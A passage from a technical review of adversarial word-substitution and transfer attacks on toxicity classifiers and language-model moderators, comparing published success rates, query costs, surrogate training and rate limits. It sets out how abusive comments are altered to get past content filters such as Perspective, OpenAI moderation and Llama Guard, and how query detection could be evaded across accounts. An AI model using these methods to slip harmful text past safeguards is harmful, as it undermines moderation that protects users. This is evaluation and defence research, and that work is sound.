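### Success rates without a limit on changes

Guo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they ran the attacks on the same short film reviews, against the same BERT model, at fixed budgets. The reviews averaged 20 words. Each cell gives the result with 50 queries, then with 150:

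| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (Maheshwary) | 90.7% → 94.6% | 31.0% → 24.1% | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| TextHoaxer | 90.7% → 94.6% | 21.6% → 15.8% | 0.79 → 0.85 |
| LeapAttack | 90.7% → 94.6% | 23.6% → 14.7% | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7% → 94.6% | 25.2% → 14.4% | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| LBA | 90.7% → 94.6% | 14.0% → 12.1% | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| TextFooler (sees scores) | 13.7% → 73.2% | 11.4% → 14.9% | 0.88 → 0.85 |

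The five decision-only attacks have identical success rates because they share the same random start, which alone determines whether an attack succeeds. They differ only in the other two columns. LBA's advantage is large at 50 queries and small at 150.

TextFooler appears far weaker at 50 queries, even though it has more information. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank words, while the random start succeeds quickly by changing a large part of the review. TextFooler's figures for words changed and similarity also cover only the reviews on which it succeeded, and at 50 queries those were presumably the easiest.

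The difference matters more on long texts. With 400 queries on 215-word reviews, the genetic search and LBA both succeeded 87.3% of the time, but the genetic search changed about 49 words per review and LBA changed about nine.

Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label short reviews altered with a budget of 100 queries. Depending on the attack, the volunteers gave 62.8% to 70.4% of the reviews their original label, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the alterations counted as successes may therefore have changed what the review said.

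Published results for TextHoaxer show how much the rules affect the success rate. All of these tests attacked BERT models on the same collection of short film reviews:

| Tested by | Query budget | Limit on changed words | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | under 10% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | none stated | 93.6% | 16.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | under 25% | 67.1% | 11.1% |
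| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | none stated | about 99% | 11.9% |

At 100 queries, the same attack succeeded on 27% of reviews in one test and 94% in another. The first test let the attack change fewer than 10% of the words, which usually means one word in a review of this length, while the second accepted whatever the search produced. Other settings also differed (Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word, for example), so the limit on changes may not explain every gap.

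The "about 99%" is calculated from the 1.0% accuracy after the attack, assuming a starting accuracy of 86%, which Maheshwary and colleagues report for BERT on these reviews.

Similarity scores aren't comparable between papers either. Liu and colleagues report a similarity of 0.74 for HQA-Attack with 11.1% of words changed, while Guo and colleagues report 0.87 with 14.4% changed. Changing more words should not normally raise similarity, so the two teams probably calculated it differently, although both name the same encoder.

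Chen and colleagues use a definition that avoids most of this confusion. For an original text $x$ with label $y$, an altered text $x'$ counts as a success only if

$$f(x') \neq y,\quad \text{Pert}(x,x') \leq \rho,\quad \text{Sim}(x,x') \geq \tau,\quad Q \leq B,$$

where Pert is the share of words changed, Sim is the similarity and $Q$ is the number of queries used. The limits $\rho$, $\tau$ and $B$ are part of the result. With a tight limit on changes, extra queries raise the success rate itself: LimeAttack went from 29.2% at 100 queries to 39.3% at 1,000. Without one, extra queries mainly bring the text closer to the original.

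These experiments used film and business reviews, news, questions sorted by topic, and pairs of sentences that may or may not follow from each other. None used abusive or hateful comments, so the percentages can't serve as estimates for a toxicity classifier.

Abusive comments could be harder or easier to attack, because an insult may depend on one word. In the pseudocode by Maheshwary and colleagues, the random start selects 30% of the positions, so in a ten-word comment it would include a single insulting word only 30% of the time. HQA-Attack's start can go through every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, which avoids the problem. But if the program reaches the insult, a harmless substitute may be enough to get the comment past the classifier. A tester who wants decision-only results for abuse has to run the attack on abusive comments and report how close the passing versions are to the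 originals.

### What a poster sees

Even decision-only access gives the attack program an immediate verdict on every text at no risk, which most people who post on a website don't get. They may see only that a comment has disappeared, perhaps hours later, and may not know whether a classifier, a moderator or complaints from other users caused it. A comment that its writer can still see may also be hidden from everyone else. Any of these can give a search run against the website a wrong verdict.

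Delayed verdicts are a serious obstacle because each query depends on the result of the previous one. If a site took a day to remove comments, the 12 queries in the toy example would take 12 days, and 100 queries would take more than three months.

Sanctions make long searches riskier still. The classifier labeled eight of the 12 toy queries toxic. If each rejection carried a 10% chance of suspension, the poster would have a $0.9^8 = 43\%$ chance of completing the search. Stopping at the first passing version would mean only three rejections, and the chance of getting that far without suspension would be 73%. Posters who only want to publish something rude have little reason to continue after that, especially since every passing attempt is already on the site for others to read and report.

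This makes it doubtful that posters would use the elaborate later stages of these attacks. Liu and colleagues accept that the objection that real attackers don't need such polished alterations may be reasonable for security. They defend their method as a way to evaluate models and make them more robust.

Some websites give posters something close to a verdict on demand. With the Discourse plugin for Perspective, someone could keep revising a comment in response to the warnings without publishing it. An attacker might also have direct access to the same commercial classifier, or prepare altered comments on a surrogate model. A tester should therefore base the query budget on what the site reveals. For a site with instant warnings, 100 queries may be realistic. A handful of attempts would be a better model of a single poster on a site that removes comments silently, though groups can share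 alterations that work.

### Detecting repeated queries

A search produces a recognisable pattern of queries. In the toy example, the program submits a dozen versions of the same sentence, and most consecutive versions differ by only one or two words out of seven. A site could compare each submission with recent ones from the same account and slow down or block a long run of near-copies.

Guo and colleagues say that sending many similar inputs increases the risk of exposure, and Yu and colleagues note that a service can deny access after too many queries in a short period. Both offer these points as reasons to use fewer queries, not as measured results, so they don't show how many attacks a service would stop by detecting similar inputs or limiting queries, or how often it would block innocent users.

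LimeAttack and PivotAttack should be easier to spot than attacks that use only synonyms, because they submit texts in which placeholders replace some of the words, and ordinary comments rarely contain these. Synonym-only attacks look more like a person redrafting a comment. People also revise their wording after a warning, so blocking any second attempt would punish writers for doing what the warning asked. An attacker could make detection harder by spreading the queries across several accounts or mixing in unrelated comments.

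A test of this defence should run the attack with detection switched on and report the attack's success rate at each query budget and the share of ordinary users the detector blocks. It should also include an attacker who knows about the detector, because a rule that catches a dozen near-copies from one account may miss them when they are spread across twelve accounts.

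## Reusing altered comments made against another model

Delays and penalties make a long search on a live website impractical, but they don't apply to a model on the attacker's own computer. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches against that local model and submits only the finished comments to the target. The altered comments can come from a collection that somebody else has published, or from an attack on a surrogate, a local model trained to imitate the target. An attacker can also skip the search and alter every word on a list of likely insults.

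### Why one model's mistakes carry over

In TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the same or similar data often learn similar features and draw similar boundaries between toxic and benign text. If two classifiers both learned to treat "fool" as a strong sign of abuse but rarely saw "dunce", replacing "fool" with "dunce" will probably lower both toxicity scores.

Hate-speech detectors seem to rely on many of the same words. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word in 1,000 texts written by language models influenced three detectors. Seven of the 15 most influential words for Perspective were also in the top 15 for both OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open detector based on RoBERTa. The seven include "weak" and "confused" as well as names of identity groups. The overlap might be smaller in ordinary comments, because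 the language models wrote the texts in response to only six prompts, and the study excluded words that appeared fewer than 20 times.

Even when two classifiers are very similar, an altered comment can fail to transfer because the search stops too early. Here are invented scores from a local model and a target, both with a threshold of 0.5:

| Comment | Local model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| only a clueless fool would post this | 0.94 | 0.96 |
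| only a clueless dunce would post this | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| only a witless dunce would post this | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The search stops at a local score of 0.48, but the target still blocks the comment. Searching until the local score is well below 0.5 would leave a margin for differences between the models, but would usually mean changing more of the comment. A tester should therefore report the local score at which the search stopped.

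Edits that exploit how a particular model processes text may not transfer well to another model. For example, a misspelling that works by breaking a word into unfamiliar subwords may have much less effect on Perspective's byte-based model.

### A published collection of altered comments

To build TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack recipes against three local classifiers. Twenty recipes were versions of ToxicTrap, and the other five were adapted from DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler, PWWS and A2T, another synonym-swapping attack. Two of the classifiers used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and were trained on Jigsaw comments. The third was a BERT model trained on tweets.

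The attacks produced 936,742 altered texts. Automatic filters removed duplicates and texts that seemed ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, which left 264,672. Reusing these texts saves testers time, since running the 20 ToxicTrap recipes against one of the Jigsaw classifiers took about 30 hours.

Zhu and colleagues sent the test portion of the collection to four systems: 38,539 texts altered from Jigsaw comments and 15,989 altered from tweets. The table shows the share that each system missed, next to its miss rate on unaltered toxic comments from the same sources:

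| System | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | Tweets, unaltered | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | not given | 8.9% | not given | 7.3% |

Zhu and colleagues call the miss rate on altered texts an attack success rate, but it includes texts whose originals the system would also have missed. For example, Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the altered Jigsaw texts and 43.8% of the unaltered comments.

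Let $m_0$ be the miss rate before alteration and $m_1$ the miss rate afterwards. If both rates covered the same comments, the success rate on comments that the system originally caught would be at least

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0},$$

because the comments it had already missed can account for at most $m_0$ of the later misses. On the Jigsaw part, this gives about 59% for Llama Guard and 30% for Detoxify.

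For OpenAI's service the formula gives a negative number, because the service missed fewer altered Jigsaw texts than unaltered ones. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' statement that the miss rate rose, which holds for the other five comparisons in the table. The miss rate was probably lower because the two groups of comments differ, not because the alterations made abuse easier to detect. The attacks used only comments that a local classifier had caught, and the filters then kept only altered texts that two other models classified as toxic. Both steps favour blatant abuse, which OpenAI's service would also catch more often. If so, the figures of 59% and 30% are too low, since the originals of the altered texts were easier to catch than the baseline suggests.

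A tester can avoid this problem by also submitting the original of each altered text to the target and counting only the pairs in which the target caught the original.

TaeBench's rates also can't be compared directly with the success rates in earlier sections, because they count altered texts rather than seed comments. Different recipes can produce several versions of one comment. Suppose a comment has five versions and each has a 30% chance of passing. If the outcomes were independent, at least one version would pass $1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%$ of the time. Versions of the same comment tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 30%.

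NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, had the lowest miss rates, but it also raised many false alarms. Zhu and colleagues altered harmless comments until a local classifier flagged them, then filtered out any that had become toxic. NeMo Guardrails flagged 60.3% of the 1,575 resulting texts that came from Jigsaw comments, compared with 81.3% for Detoxify, 33.4% for OpenAI's service and 3.5% for Llama Guard. It may have done well on the altered abuse partly because it flags text readily, since a system that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero. Without its miss rate on the unaltered comments, we can't tell how much the alterations affected it.

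These results are for older systems. OpenAI has replaced the model in the test, text-moderation-007, with omni-moderation. The test used the original Llama Guard, and Meta has since released versions 2, 3 and 4. NeMo Guardrails can work with different language models, so its result mostly reflects GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Detoxify's weights are public, so anyone can still repeat that part of the test.

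### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

TaeBench's local classifiers were trained on human labels, not on the outputs of the four systems they were later used to test. A surrogate model is trained on the target's outputs, so its mistakes should be more like the target's.

Shen and colleagues trained surrogates for Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's older text-moderation model. They started with 7,282 texts from language models, half of them hateful, and used 80% for training. They sent these texts to each target, then trained BERT and RoBERTa models to reproduce the answers by minimising

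$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(H'(x_k) - y'_k\big)^2,$$

where $H'(x_k)$ is the surrogate's output for text $x_k$ and $y'_k$ is the target's answer.

It isn't clear whether these answers were scores or verdicts. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker receives both, but write that the surrogates learned from the "returned labels", which suggests verdicts. The squared error in the formula works with either. Scores would give the surrogate more information, so anyone applying the results to decision-only access should first check the training code.

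On texts held back from training, the surrogates agreed with their targets 93% to 96% of the time. Shen and colleagues then ran TextFooler on the surrogates, using 120 hateful texts that all three targets had caught, and submitted each altered text once to the target its surrogate imitated. The attack on the RoBERTa surrogate for Perspective succeeded 99.2% of the time, but 47.1% of the altered texts also passed Perspective. For OpenAI's model, success fell from 95.6% on the surrogate to 32.7% on the target, and for TweetHate from 96.6% to 49.6%.

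High agreement on ordinary texts doesn't prevent such a drop, because the attack searches for texts that the surrogate gets wrong. For each comment it attacked, TextFooler submitted an average of 354 texts to the RoBERTa surrogate for Perspective. If the surrogate and Perspective disagreed on 5% of those, that would be about 18 texts. The search accepts a version that passes the surrogate even if Perspective would flag it.

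The setup also favoured the surrogates. The 120 attacked texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, which included 80% of the dataset's hateful examples. Unless Shen and colleagues removed the attacked texts from the training data, the surrogates would have been trained on the target's outputs for about 96 of the 120 originals. An attacker with comments on other subjects might get worse results.

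Using the surrogate's gradients in TextFooler helped only slightly. With RoBERTa surrogates, it raised the success rate on the targets by 0.02 to 0.05, or two to five comments out of about 120. With BERT surrogates, it added less than 0.01.

### The 2026 rerun

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, trained new surrogates and repeated the experiment. They used omni-moderation because OpenAI had deprecated the model in the original test. They attacked the original 120 texts, a new random sample of 120 from the same dataset, and 120 from a new dataset that they generated themselves. The table gives the success rates on the targets without gradients:

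| Surrogate and target | Original test | Rerun, same texts | Rerun, new sample | Rerun, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Perspective | 47.1% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| RoBERTa, OpenAI | 32.7% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 40.2% |
| RoBERTa, TweetHate | 49.6% | 59.7% | 52.1% | 43.7% |
| BERT, Perspective | 37.8% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| BERT, OpenAI | 25.4% | 22.1% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| BERT, TweetHate | 20.8% | 20.2% | 21.0% | 18.5% |

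The rerun confirms that these attacks often transfer, but their success rates are unstable. With a RoBERTa surrogate, success against TweetHate rose from 49.6% to 59.7% on the same texts. Direct attacks on TweetHate gave nearly the same results as before, so the increase probably came from training a new surrogate rather than from a change in TweetHate. A tester should therefore train several surrogates and report the range of results.

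Because the results vary, it is hard to tell whether omni-moderation is more resistant than the model it replaced. With a RoBERTa surrogate, success against OpenAI's service fell by about five percentage points on the same texts, but on the new dataset it was higher than in the original test. Becker and colleagues also found that six of the original 120 texts had passed OpenAI's older model unaltered. The original test had selected texts that scored above 0.055 but counted an attack as successful when the score fell below 0.37. They think this mismatch in thresholds made the older model look more vulnerable than it was.

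A surrogate's architecture seems to matter more than its agreement with the target. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model, although Shen and colleagues write that their surrogates had a different architecture from the target. Attacks on TweetHate succeeded 44% to 60% of the time with a RoBERTa surrogate and 19% to 21% with a BERT surrogate. The two surrogates had similar rates of agreement with TweetHate in the original test, 95.5% and 93.3%, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that an attack will transfer.

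Becker and colleagues conclude that gradients slightly improve these attacks, but their results are mixed. On the original texts, gradients raised the success rate in five of the six combinations of surrogate and target and made no difference in the sixth. On the new sample, they raised it in two, made no difference in one and lowered it in three.

### Counting the training queries

Shen and colleagues report one query to the target per attacked comment, compared with an average of 329 when TextFooler attacked Perspective directly. This leaves out the roughly 5,800 queries that provided the surrogate's training data. If $T$ is the number of training queries, $N$ the number of comments attacked and $s$ the success rate on the target, the number of queries per successful comment is

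$$\frac{T + N}{sN}.$$

For Perspective, with $T = 5{,}826$ and $s = 0.471$, the cost depends heavily on how many comments share the same surrogate. The direct attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, so it needed about $329 \div 0.966 = 341$ queries per success:

| Comments attacked | Queries per success with a surrogate | Queries per success, direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,239 | 341 |
| 37 | 336 | 341 |
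| 120 | 105 | 341 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 341 |

The surrogate saves queries only if the attacker uses it for at least 37 comments. For the 120 texts in the experiment, attacking through the surrogate took less than a third as many queries per success as the direct attack, but still far more than one. Testers who want to measure agreement need another 1,456 queries for the held-back texts.

An attacker can need fewer queries per success with a smaller surrogate dataset. With only 100 training texts, the success rate against TweetHate fell from 49.6% to 23.3%. But attacking 120 comments would then take 220 queries, or about eight per success, compared with 100 per success for a surrogate trained on the full dataset. Shen and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of queries an attacker would need.

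Counting the training queries also reduces the claimed 13-fold speedup from using a surrogate to attack Perspective. That figure compares 2.8 seconds per comment on the surrogate with 37.9 seconds for a direct attack. At the query speed in the original test, the training queries would take about 11 minutes. Attacking 120 comments would then take about 17 minutes plus the time needed to train the surrogate, compared with 76 minutes for direct attacks, so using the surrogate would be at most 4.4 times faster.

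The texts in Shen and colleagues' dataset differ from one another much more than the successive versions of one comment that a direct search sends. A limit on each account's total queries might therefore work better against an attacker collecting training data than their suggestion of looking for many similar requests. An attacker who could reach the classifier only by posting on a website would have to post all 5,826 texts, about half of them hateful, and would probably be banned long before finishing. The method is more practical when the website uses a commercial service that the attacker can also query directly.

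### Altering words without any queries

An attacker can use public data, rather than queries to the target classifier, to learn which words to alter. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) trained a logistic regression model on about 1.8 million labelled comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition. The model gives each word a weight for how strongly it predicts toxicity. The researchers then altered the 50,000 words with the highest weights wherever they appeared in the test comments.

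For each listed word, their program randomly chose to scramble the word's middle letters, replace some letters with look-alikes, or substitute a similar word from a dictionary. It also repeated harmless phrases from the comment at the end to dilute the abuse. The program never queried the target model or checked whether an edit had worked.

The published rule for dictionary substitutions seems to contain a mistake. It accepts a word when the edit distance is more than 0.75 of the word length, which would mean changing most of the letters. But one of the examples changes "professor" to "predessor", which replaces only 2 of the 9 letters, or 0.22 of the word length. Kurita and colleagues probably meant a similarity above 0.75, so anyone repeating the test should check their code.

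They measured recall, the share of toxic comments that each classifier caught, on Wikipedia comments and on tweets:

| Classifier | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after | Tweets, before | Tweets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 34.4% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| fastText-based network | 90.2% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| ELMo-based network | 88.7% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 35.0% |
| BERT | 91.4% | 59.7% | 72.1% | 34.2% |

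On Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall fell by 35% of its starting value, so after the changes it must have missed at least 35% of the comments it had caught before. On tweets, the figure was at least 53%. Most of the effect on BERT came from the altered words, since repeating harmless phrases without altering any words lowered its recall on Wikipedia comments only to 88.2%.

The method makes unnecessary edits because it has no way to check which ones are needed. With 50,000 words on its list, it altered ordinary words such as "needs" and "nothing" along with the insults, yet the list missed some obviously abusive words. A search with access to verdicts could undo the unnecessary changes, so its output may be easier to read. However, a small study with ten people found no significant difference in how toxic the original and altered comments seemed.

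Emmery and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, replaced words instead of misspelling them. They trained a simple classifier on posts from Formspring, a question-and-answer site, and ranked the words in each bullying message by how much deleting each one changed the classifier's score. They replaced the highest-ranked words, usually one to three per message, with suggestions from a language model. They produced up to five versions of each message and kept them whether or not they changed any classifier's prediction.

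The target, a BERT classifier trained on messages from other sites, caught 53.7% of the unaltered bullying messages. It caught 42.1% when Emmery and colleagues used the Formspring classifier to choose which words to replace and a version of BERT adapted to suggest synonyms to replace them. When they chose the words with a Detoxify model instead, it caught 36.2%. A better local model can therefore make an attack stronger, even if it was trained on different data and without the target's outputs.

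Some of the missed messages may no longer have been bullying. In one example, the suggested replacements for "dweeb" included "baby" and "teenager". Emmery and colleagues used automatic measures to check whether the messages kept their meaning, but noticed that one scored opposites about the same as better substitutes.

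## Testing commercial services and language-model moderators

Comments written to fool a surrogate model often fail against the real service. Attacking the service directly works much better and tests the system that websites use. However, the provider decides how fast testers can query the model and can change or withdraw it.

### Five attacks on three detectors

Besides their transfer attacks, Shen and colleagues attacked Perspective, OpenAI's text-moderation model and TweetHate directly, using the same 120 hateful texts. Language models had written these texts in reply to prompts such as "Say something negative about" an identity group, and all three detectors had flagged them. The five attack programs had access to the detectors' scores. Four were DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler, and the fifth used a small language model to paraphrase the whole text.

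Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per text:

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI text-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2%, 126 | 72.8%, 100 | 75.8%, 82 |
| TextBugger | 84.9%, 194 | 83.3%, 137 | 78.3%, 131 |
| PWWS | 93.3%, 504 | 90.3%, 456 | 88.3%, 457 |
| TextFooler | 96.6%, 329 | 97.4%, 222 | 97.5%, 207 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4%, 19 | 93.9%, 11 | 83.3%, 17 |

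TextFooler evaded all three detectors almost every time while changing 11% to 12% of the words. Paraphrasing needed the fewest queries, but fewer than half of the paraphrases that people checked were still as hateful as the originals.

If the average query counts include failed attacks, DeepWordBug used about 161 queries for each text it got past Perspective, compared with 341 for TextFooler and 540 for PWWS. An attacker with many texts and a limited number of queries would therefore get more of them through with DeepWordBug. TextFooler is the better choice for a tester who wants to know how many texts can be made to pass.

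The original DeepWordBug doesn't check the score between edits, so it would have used the same number of queries on every detector. Here the average ranged from 82 to 126 queries on the same texts, so this must have been a different version that checked the score between edits.

The results also can't show whether Perspective became easier to evade over the years. In the 2018 tests, TextBugger succeeded on 60.1% of the comments it tried on Perspective and changed 5.6% of the words. Here it succeeded on 84.9% and changed 18.1%, but with different texts and a different threshold. Shen and colleagues may also have used a different Perspective score. They define hate speech for Perspective in the words Jigsaw uses for identity attacks, which suggests they used the identity-attack score instead of the general toxicity score. A site that blocks comments by their toxicity score might still have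 caught some of the altered texts.

The choice of texts probably affected the success rates. A text that all three detectors flag is likely to be more blatant, and so harder to disguise, than one that only Perspective flags. The detectors were also better at classifying machine-written texts than human ones. Perspective's F1 was 0.821 on the machine-written texts and 0.679 on comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, while OpenAI's model scored 0.852 and 0.632. Human comments might therefore be easier to disguise, but Shen and colleagues didn't attack any.

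### The same attacks on new texts

Becker and colleagues repeated these attacks in their 2026 rerun, first on the original 120 texts and then on a new random sample of 120 from the same dataset. These are the success rates of the four word and character attacks on the two detectors that appeared in both tests:

| Target and attack | Original test | Rerun, same texts | Rerun, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
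| Perspective, DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Perspective, TextBugger | 84.9% | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| Perspective, PWWS | 93.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% |
| Perspective, TextFooler | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| TweetHate, DeepWordBug | 75.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| TweetHate, TextBugger | 78.3% | 77.5% | 69.4% |
| TweetHate, PWWS | 88.3% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| TweetHate, TextFooler | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.1% |

In the rerun on the same texts, seven of the eight success rates were within one percentage point of the original. Shen and colleagues had sent their findings to Jigsaw, which acknowledged them, but Perspective was no harder to evade. Its scores may have changed slightly, since TextFooler's average number of queries against it fell from 329 to 322, while the average against TweetHate, whose weights are fixed, stayed at 207.

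On the new sample, Perspective's rates fell by 7.8 points on average, TweetHate's by 4.6, and those for OpenAI's newer model by only 1.9. Becker and colleagues report an average fall of 6.2 points for OpenAI's model and TweetHate, but 6.2 matches the average of their figures for Perspective and TweetHate.

Becker and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the mismatched thresholds in the original test, which let six of the 120 texts pass OpenAI's older model unaltered.

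This explanation doesn't fit the published rates for OpenAI's model well, since they mostly match a total of 114 texts, not 120. For example, 111 out of 114 is 97.4%, and no whole number out of 120 gives that rate. The six texts therefore seem to have been left out of the calculation, and if so, they didn't raise that model's rates.

The six doubtful texts also cannot explain the drop on Perspective, where the threshold was 0.356 both for choosing texts and for judging success. TextFooler's 96.6% success rate there matches 115 out of 119 texts. If all six doubtful texts were among the successes, removing them would leave 109 out of 113, or 96.5%, which is still far above the 88.3% on the new sample.

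The original selection also had more texts from ordinary prompts than a random draw would have had, about 20 instead of about six. About 95% of the eligible texts came from jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a language model's safeguards, but only 83% of the selected texts did. If the texts from ordinary prompts were milder, they would also have been easier to disguise.

A site can't combine the detection rate of OpenAI's model with TextFooler's success rate, because the two figures are for different thresholds. Shen and colleagues report that the model caught 89.6% of the hateful texts in the whole dataset, apparently at a threshold near 0.055. TextFooler's 97.4% success rate is for a threshold of 0.37. At 0.055 the attack would have had to lower the scores much further, and at 0.37 the model would have caught fewer texts to begin with.

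### How precise a rate from 120 texts is

Even a random sample of 120 texts leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 116 successes out of 120, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.7% to 98.7%, and 115 out of 119 gives almost the same interval. TextFooler's success rates against the three detectors differ by less than one percentage point, so the original test can't show which detector resists it best. Estimating a rate of 97% to within one point either way would take about 1,100 texts.

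TextFooler's rate on the new sample, 88.3%, is below the lower bound of the interval for the original sample. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the original texts were apparently not chosen at random.

Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for the difference between the samples, but the calculation treats 12 success rates as independent. All 12 come from the same two sets of texts, and if a set has many texts that are easy to attack, most of its rates will be higher. The drop may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

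Small differences in the threshold can also matter. When Becker and colleagues tried different thresholds for each detector, TweetHate's F1 hardly changed over a wide range, but F1 for Perspective and OpenAI's newer model peaked and then fell because more of their scores were in the middle of the scale. A tester who reports a success rate for either of these two detectors should also report the threshold.

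### OpenAI's older and newer models

Here are the results of the direct attacks on text-moderation and on omni-moderation, which replaced it:

| Attack | text-moderation, original test | omni-moderation, same texts | omni-moderation, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
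| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

Becker and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about five points. That average ignores the direction of each difference, so TextFooler's higher success rate on the new model counts as an improvement. It also includes a restricted version of TextFooler, which can't change words for identity groups and whose success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. Subtracting increases from decreases gives an average improvement of about four points with the restricted attack and 2.5 points, or about three of the 114 texts, without it.

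There is better evidence that evading omni-moderation takes more work. On the same texts, TextFooler needed an average of 310 queries, compared with 222 for the older model, and changed 13.9% of the words instead of 11.0%. With a limit on queries or changed words, the newer model would probably do better than it does in the table.

Becker and colleagues used a threshold of 0.37 for both models, although the same score may not mean the same thing in each. If omni-moderation generally gives higher scores, it will seem harder to evade at a fixed threshold, but it will also flag more harmless comments. A fairer comparison would use a separate threshold for each model, chosen so that both flag the same share of harmless comments.

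Whichever threshold is fairest, omni-moderation was far from secure at 0.37. Even DeepWordBug, the weakest attack, got 71.1% of the texts past it.

### What rate limits do to a test

Shen and colleagues' TextFooler attack on Perspective took 38 seconds per text. When Becker and colleagues reran the test, they used almost the same number of queries, but the attack took 321 seconds per text because their free account allowed only one query a second.

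Limits haven't always been so strict. Kahu and Ahuja started with ten queries a second and got 50 after asking for more. Here is how long TextFooler would take at each speed, with 322 queries per text:

| Queries per second | One text | 120 texts | 1,100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 minutes | 10.7 hours | 4.1 days |
| 10 | 32 seconds | 1.1 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 50 | 6 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.0 hours |

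At one query per second, testing a single attack on a sample large enough for a margin of error of one percentage point would take four days. Testers with slow access therefore tend to use small samples.

A higher limit doesn't always help. Perspective takes about a tenth of a second to answer, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so a program that waits for each reply can send only about ten queries a second. To use all 50, the tester would have to attack several texts at once, or send all the queries that rank one text's words at the same time. The ranking queries don't depend on each other, but the program has to choose a replacement for one word before it can move on to the next.

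OpenAI limited Becker and colleagues to 10,000 tokens a minute. Long comments use up this allowance faster because they need more queries and each query uses more tokens. If every word is one token, ranking the words of an $n$-word comment uses about $n^2$ tokens. That is 400 for a 20-word comment, but 40,000, or four minutes' allowance, for a 200-word one. Putting several texts into one request doesn't get around a limit on tokens.

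Rate limits do little to stop somebody who wants to publish one insult and can wait five minutes, but they matter more against a campaign. At one query a second, an attacker using TextFooler could run about 268 texts a day through one account, and about 259 of them would get past Perspective if the original success rate held.

### When the provider changes or withdraws the model

A success rate for a commercial service applies only to the model that was running on the day of the test. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users choose a version. It announced updates in a discussion group but said it couldn't cover all of them.

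Hartmann and colleagues describe how an update to Perspective changed test results. Other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of sentence openings that developers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark changed.

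After an update of that size, comments that the new model no longer catches would drop out of the attacked set, and others would be closer to the threshold and easier to push below it. A tester can detect such an update by scoring a fixed set of unaltered comments at the start and end of each test. If those scores change, the model has changed, and the tester shouldn't combine results from before and after the update.

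OpenAI lets users request a dated version of its model. Becker and colleagues used the 26 September 2024 version, so other testers can attack the same model for as long as OpenAI offers it. The results of Becker and colleagues may not hold for the model currently labeled "latest".

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February and won't help users move to another service. Someone who already has access can still run a test this month. At one query a second, TextFooler could attack about 7,000 texts in the remaining 26 days.

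After that, nobody will be able to repeat the attacks on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will be able to check how it rated existing comments. But a search needs scores for new texts it generates as it runs, and a fixed list can't provide them. Somebody could train a surrogate on the published scores, but the success rate of attacks on it would measure the surrogate's robustness rather than Perspective's.

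### What a language-model moderator reveals

With Perspective, the attacker gets a number. A language model that moderates comments normally writes its answer in words, and what the attacker can learn from that depends on how the operator has set it up. Suppose a model moderates the toy comment "only a clueless fool would post this", and the attacker masks one word at a time:

| Text submitted | Written verdict | Written rating out of 10 | Probability of "toxic" |
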